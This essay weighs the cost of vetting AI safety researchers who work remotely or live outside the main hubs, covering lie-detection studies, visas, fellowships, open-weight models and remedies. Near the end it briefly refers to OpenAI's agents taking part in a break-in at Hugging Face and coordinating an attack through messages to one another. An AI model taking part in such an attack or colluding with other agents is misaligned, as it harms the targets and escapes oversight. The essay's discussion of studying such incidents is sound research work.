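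Experience doesn't seem to help much in spotting lies. George and Luo (2019), in *The Effects of Media Differences and Expertise on Deception Detection Accuracy*, showed interview clips to human resources experts and students, and the experts were no more accurate. Both groups did better with picture and sound than with sound alone, which favours a video call over a phone call. This doesn't show that meeting in person would be better still. Bond and DePaulo found that people judge lies they can hear more accurately than lies they can only see, and a video call carries the voice well.

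Talking to someone may even make them harder to judge. People tend to believe that the person they are talking with is honest. According to the theory behind *Does participation affect deception success*, a liar can also use the conversation to make their performance more convincing as they go.

What an interviewer asks probably matters more than whether the interview is in person or over video. In a study described on the website of the National Communication Association, a US scholarly society, interviewers asked people whether anyone had cheated during an experiment. When the interviewer followed up with "Why should I believe you?", observers did no better than chance at detecting lies. The researchers contrast this with asking what the person's partner will say when interviewed. The interviewer can check the answer to that question, and it works equally well over video.

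If an employer pays for a flight, the purpose should therefore be to confirm the applicant's identity or hand over a security key, as described earlier, since a good impression from meeting in person should count for very little.

### Remote and on-site staff

These studies don't establish whether remote staff are more likely to betray an employer, because none compares them with on-site staff. The indirect evidence is mixed. In the defence cases, most of the thieves whose methods are known took material out of the workplace in person, and Alfozan is accused of bugging a room he could reach only because he worked on site. But defence staff mostly had to work on site, so these cases can't show how often remote staff would have betrayed their employers.

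Colleagues are an imperfect safeguard in an office too. In 32 of the 83 cases that Jaros and colleagues studied, someone noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest, and in 23 of those somebody reported it. The public record mentions no such observation in the other 51. MITRE tested reporting more directly, using three increasingly explicit messages based on real approaches by foreign adversaries, and found the low reporting rate mentioned earlier. Such messages can reach people at home or in an office.

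Working at home exposes material to people the employer hasn't vetted. Of the 62 offenders in Herbig's study who had no security clearance when they began, 21 relied on an accomplice who had access. One was Gwendolyn Myers, who copied out the notes and documents that her husband brought home. Working in a government office didn't stop him from taking them, but a remote researcher wouldn't have to carry anything out.

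A fair comparison would count incidents per year among remote and on-site staff with similar jobs and access. It would also have to adjust for detection, since a company may log its remote staff more closely and so catch more of their incidents. Without such figures, an employer can't put a likelihood ratio on remote work itself. It can still set stricter limits for remote staff where it has less control over the device or the room, but that is a judgement about the harm a leak could do, not about the researcher's honesty.

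## What vetting costs researchers outside the main hubs

When an organisation sets stricter limits for remote staff, it disadvantages some honest people because of where they live. Suppose three researchers are equally good at finding flaws in AI safeguards, and none has a security clearance. One is a US citizen in San Francisco. Another is the Kenyan researcher from the earlier examples, who has just moved to London on a work visa. The third is a Peruvian in Lima, and Peru has no AI safety institute.

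### Three researchers with equal skill

| Task | San Francisco | London | Lima |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study models that anyone can download | Now | Now | Now |
| Join the Anthropic Fellows programme | At the next intake | At the next intake, if the visa allows it | After getting permission to work in the US, UK or Canada |
| Join a government team that needs no clearance | CAISI, after federal employment checks | UK AISI, after a BPSS check | UK AISI, after a visa, a move and a BPSS check |
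| Test unreleased models as a company employee | After the company's checks | Same, plus an export licence if the material needs one | Usually after a visa and a move as well |
| Do government work on SECRET material | About six and a half months after finding a sponsor | After two to five years of residence, plus vetting | Same as London, counted from the move |
| Do government work on TOP SECRET material | About eight months after finding a sponsor | After about ten years of residence, plus vetting | Same as London, counted from the move |

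The American waits are recent processing times for contractors' staff.

The newcomer in London can get access to unreleased models almost as easily as the American. UK AISI lists early access to several of them as a benefit of working there, and not all of its teams require a clearance. The American's main advantage is in classified work, because the newcomer may have to wait years before vetting can start.

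The researcher in Lima can be sure of being able to do only the first task from home. A company could give them remote access to an unreleased model, but it would have to check foreign records, look into export rules and probably do without a referee it already trusts. Waiting in Lima doesn't help, because years spent in Peru don't count towards British residence.

Citizenship can matter as much as location. Under the June 2026 order, a foreign engineer in San Francisco could have lost access to two models for over two weeks despite having the same job as an American colleague.

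### Who is affected

There is no good count of AI safety researchers by country. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), which gathers published material on hiring in the field, found many gaps and often only outdated or unreliable sources.

About 70% of leading US-based AI researchers were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023, according to a Georgetown University research group cited by Just Security. A rule against foreign persons would exclude fewer than that, because some have become citizens or hold green cards. The figure is for AI research in general, and it covers people who already live in the United States, so it is evidence about exposure to nationality limits rather than exclusion because of distance.

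Counts of published papers are a better guide to distance from the main hubs. *AI safety*, a dataset from Georgetown's Emerging Technology Observatory, covers English-language articles from 2019 to 2024. Of these, 21% have at least one author at an American organisation, 12% at a Chinese one, 5% at a German one, and 4% each at British and Indian ones. No African or Latin American country is in the top ten by number of articles. This could change quickly, since India's output grew nearly sixteenfold over the period.

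ETO's definition of safety is very broad. American organisations alone contributed to nearly 12,000 of its articles, whereas *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the whole field had only about 1,100 full-time-equivalent workers in 2025, 600 of them in technical research. ETO's earlier post *Still a drop in the bucket* also cautions that its count leaves out articles published only in Chinese and research that isn't public, so much of the work on sensitive material is missing.

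The smaller field dedicated to AI safety seems to be much more geographically concentrated. *There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs* places most of the field's talent in San Francisco, Berkeley, London, Oxford and Washington. This is the author's impression rather than a count, but the best-known fellowships have their offices in some of these cities.

### What fellowships and grants require

A fellowship could help someone who has nobody to vouch for them, because a mentor in the field gets to know their work. MATS, one of the best known, pairs fellows with researchers at AI companies and non-profits for 12 weeks. Its next programme starts in Berkeley and London on 19 January 2027. People of all nationalities can apply, and MATS reports that roughly half of its fellows are international.

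Visas can still be a problem. According to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, the programme supports J-1 exchange visas for people going to Berkeley but offers no visa help for London, though it suggests London to people who have trouble getting a US visa. If the United States refused the researcher in Lima a visa, they would need to arrange their own permission to enter Britain or ask to take part remotely.

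MATS considers remote participation only for exceptional candidates, case by case, and the decision depends largely on the mentor's preference. Fellows who continue for another 6 to 12 months can work remotely if their mentor endorses it. For its separate Residency, MATS expects people to spend at least a third of their time in its offices in London, Berkeley or Washington.

The Anthropic Fellows programme had stricter work-permission rules for its cohorts starting in May and July 2026. Fellows had to live in the United States, Britain or Canada for the four months and have the right to work there full time, and Anthropic didn't sponsor visas. Fellows could work remotely within those countries, but the researcher in Lima couldn't take part from home. The one in London might not qualify either, if their visa ties them to a single employer.

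Anthropic's location rule does little to protect secrets, because its fellows mainly use open-source models and public interfaces that anyone can pay for. The rule probably has more to do with employment and tax law. But it affects who gets sensitive work later, because many fellows get full-time job offers. Anthropic puts the share at over 40% for earlier cohorts, while Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* gives a range of 25–50%.

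In its answers to applicants, MATS doesn't say which models or data remote fellows may use. A mentor who works at an AI company would presumably have to follow the employer's rules, so two remote fellows in the same cohort could have quite different access.

Grants are easier to get from abroad. AISI's *The Alignment Project* describes an international fund, started in 2025, that awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects. According to the British government's listing for the fund, universities were eligible if they could receive public research funding in their own country, and non-profits if they were registered there. A university in Lima could therefore have applied, but an independent researcher would have needed to apply through an organisation.

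Grantees could get computing power, credits for using models and advice from an AISI expert. The listed benefits don't include access to unreleased models. The fund has closed, and AISI thought it was unlikely to run a similar one in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. Its smaller Challenge Fund offered £50,000 to £200,000 per project and a chance to work with AISI's experts. AISI said those experts could draw on the research in their own model tests.

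### How much work needs sensitive material

Anthropic's fellows are good evidence that researchers can do useful safety work without access to secrets. Over 80% of those in earlier cohorts produced papers, mostly without any special access. Most safety papers at the main machine-learning conferences are about topics such as the internal workings of models, training methods and adversarial attacks. Researchers can study all of these on open-weight models, which anyone can download. Few papers test dangerous capabilities, though this is partly because companies and governments don't publish much of that work.

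Open-weight models are also not far behind the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) looks up when a publicly available closed model first matched each open model's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI uses a different index and puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months.

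The practical gap may be larger. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of 4–6 months on those with public questions, but 8–10 months on those with private ones. One possible reason is that developers, deliberately or not, train their models on the public questions. Raschka's estimate also leaves out private models, and companies may have reached the same scores earlier with those.

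For some research, an open model is better than a closed one because the researcher in Lima can retrain it and change its internals. Few companies let outsiders do that with their own models. The main obstacle is the cost of running a very large model. MATS gives technical fellows up to $16,000 a month for computing and Anthropic about $15,000, so a grant could cover this cost without anyone vetting the researcher.

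No open model can replace a particular unreleased one. If a company wants to know whether its next model will help with a cyberattack, someone has to test that model with its actual safeguards. Incident records are just as hard to replace. Researchers could use open models to simulate the July break-in at Hugging Face, but to learn why OpenAI's agents took part, they would need the transcripts that METR's team read on OpenAI's premises.

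Vetting therefore probably keeps the researcher in Lima out of a minority of safety work. That minority includes the tests a company uses to decide whether to release a model.

### Whether exclusion is worth the cost

Excluding someone does the most damage when few other people have the same skill. Suppose a company wants to check whether its safeguards work as well in Quechua, a language spoken in the Andes, as in English. If it has no qualified speaker in San Francisco and won't consider anyone in Peru, it will probably skip the test or rely on machine translation. An attacker who speaks Quechua could then find a weakness before the company does.

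Some of the people American companies turn away may also go to China. Just Security notes that China's recruiters have approached even leading researchers with no ties to the country.

A field based in a few cities may also overlook important problems. *Whose fairness?* (2026) finds that topics in AI bias research vary weakly to moderately by country, and that the Global South is largely underrepresented in the collaboration network. This is only indirect evidence about AI safety, and different priorities aren't necessarily better ones. *There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs* gives an anecdotal example from AI safety. Its author thinks the British and Bay Area communities have distinct priorities, and that the debate between them improves the work of both.

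Excluding remote researchers can also weaken independent checks on companies. A company that accepts only testers it already knows will tend to choose people who have friends there or hope to work there. A professor in Lima with a secure salary could publish a critical report at less personal risk. But that is due more to the salary than the distance, since a remote contractor may need a reference from the company.

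The case for excluding remote researchers is that someone who is rejected can do other useful work, while nobody can take back stolen weights. If 20 people near a company's office could do the job equally well, choosing a researcher in Lima brings almost no benefit, so even a small extra risk is a reason to hire someone nearby. Having many researchers in one place may also have advantages, as *There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs* acknowledges.

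This argument works better for one job than for the whole field, because if 50 organisations all follow it, they will hire from the same few cities and all lack whatever skills are rare there. It also can't justify location rules for work on public models, since there is nothing secret to leak. As with limits on nationality, exclusion is much easier to defend for model weights and weapons transcripts than for limited queries to a model that the company will release a few weeks later.

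### Remedies

Organisations already use parts of several remedies, though mostly for their own staff or for people in a few countries.

| Remedy | What exists | What is still only an idea |
|---|---|---|
| Access that grows with trusted work | Fellowships that lead to jobs, and stricter bug bounty programmes for proven hackers | A common scale for earning access to unreleased models |
| Regional secure rooms | Government facilities for cleared staff | Shared rooms for safety researchers in countries without an institute |
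| Recognition of another body's vetting | Allied governments' agreements, and some US export exemptions | One private check that several AI companies accept |
| Paid waiting time | Stipends for research on public models | Pay for outsiders while a clearance or licence is pending |
| Cleaned data | Redacted reports on incidents | Regular releases of cleaned transcripts |

**Growing access** in stages is probably the easiest remedy to start with. The researcher in Lima could work with a company's staff on open models for three months, then query an unreleased model under a daily limit, and then study its internals through a controlled interface. At each stage, the company would learn how carefully the researcher handles its material before granting access that would make a leak much more harmful. But the XZ Utils attacker also earned access by doing good work, so a company shouldn't hand over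 weights as a reward for years of good behaviour.

**Regional secure rooms** would mainly help people who can't get visas. UK AISI staff can already work from government offices in six other British cities, including Edinburgh and Cardiff, but those offices don't help someone in Peru. If a secure room in Lima cost $500,000 a year to run, and each researcher would otherwise make four trips a year to San Francisco at $4,000 each, the room would be cheaper only if at least 32 researchers used it. Using the room also wouldn't avoid export controls.

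Sharing vetting results would save researchers from repeating the same checks. A non-profit could vet someone once and, with their permission, share the result with five companies. Suppose a spy applies to all five, and each check has a 50% chance of missing the spy. If the companies rely on the non-profit's check, the spy has a 50% chance of getting into all five and otherwise gets into none. With five independent checks, the spy has only about a 3% chance of getting into all five, but about a 97% chance of getting into at least one. A shared check is therefore safer if the companies all hold the same secret, and riskier if each holds a different one.

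Governments' existing agreements don't help a researcher in Lima much. US export rules sometimes accept a clearance from the government of the employer's country, but a Peruvian who has never done government work is unlikely to have one.

Paying researchers while they wait can solve a processing delay. At the MATS stipend of $6,400 a month, supporting someone through an eight-month American clearance would cost about $51,000, and they could do research on public models in the meantime. But supporting someone through ten years of British residence at the same rate would cost $768,000. Changing the residence rule, or giving that person work that doesn't need the clearance, would be more sensible.

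**Cleaned data** could reach the most people because anyone could use it without vetting. A company could remove working attack commands from its incident transcripts but leave in the agents' plans and messages to each other. It would have to do this carefully, since a language model has identified some of the scientists in interviews that Anthropic had partly redacted. The company might also remove evidence of its own mistakes, so it could let an independent researcher compare the cleaned transcripts with the originals and report any important gaps, much as METR's team did for its redacted report. The researcher in Lima could then study how the agents organised an attack without seeing the commands they used.
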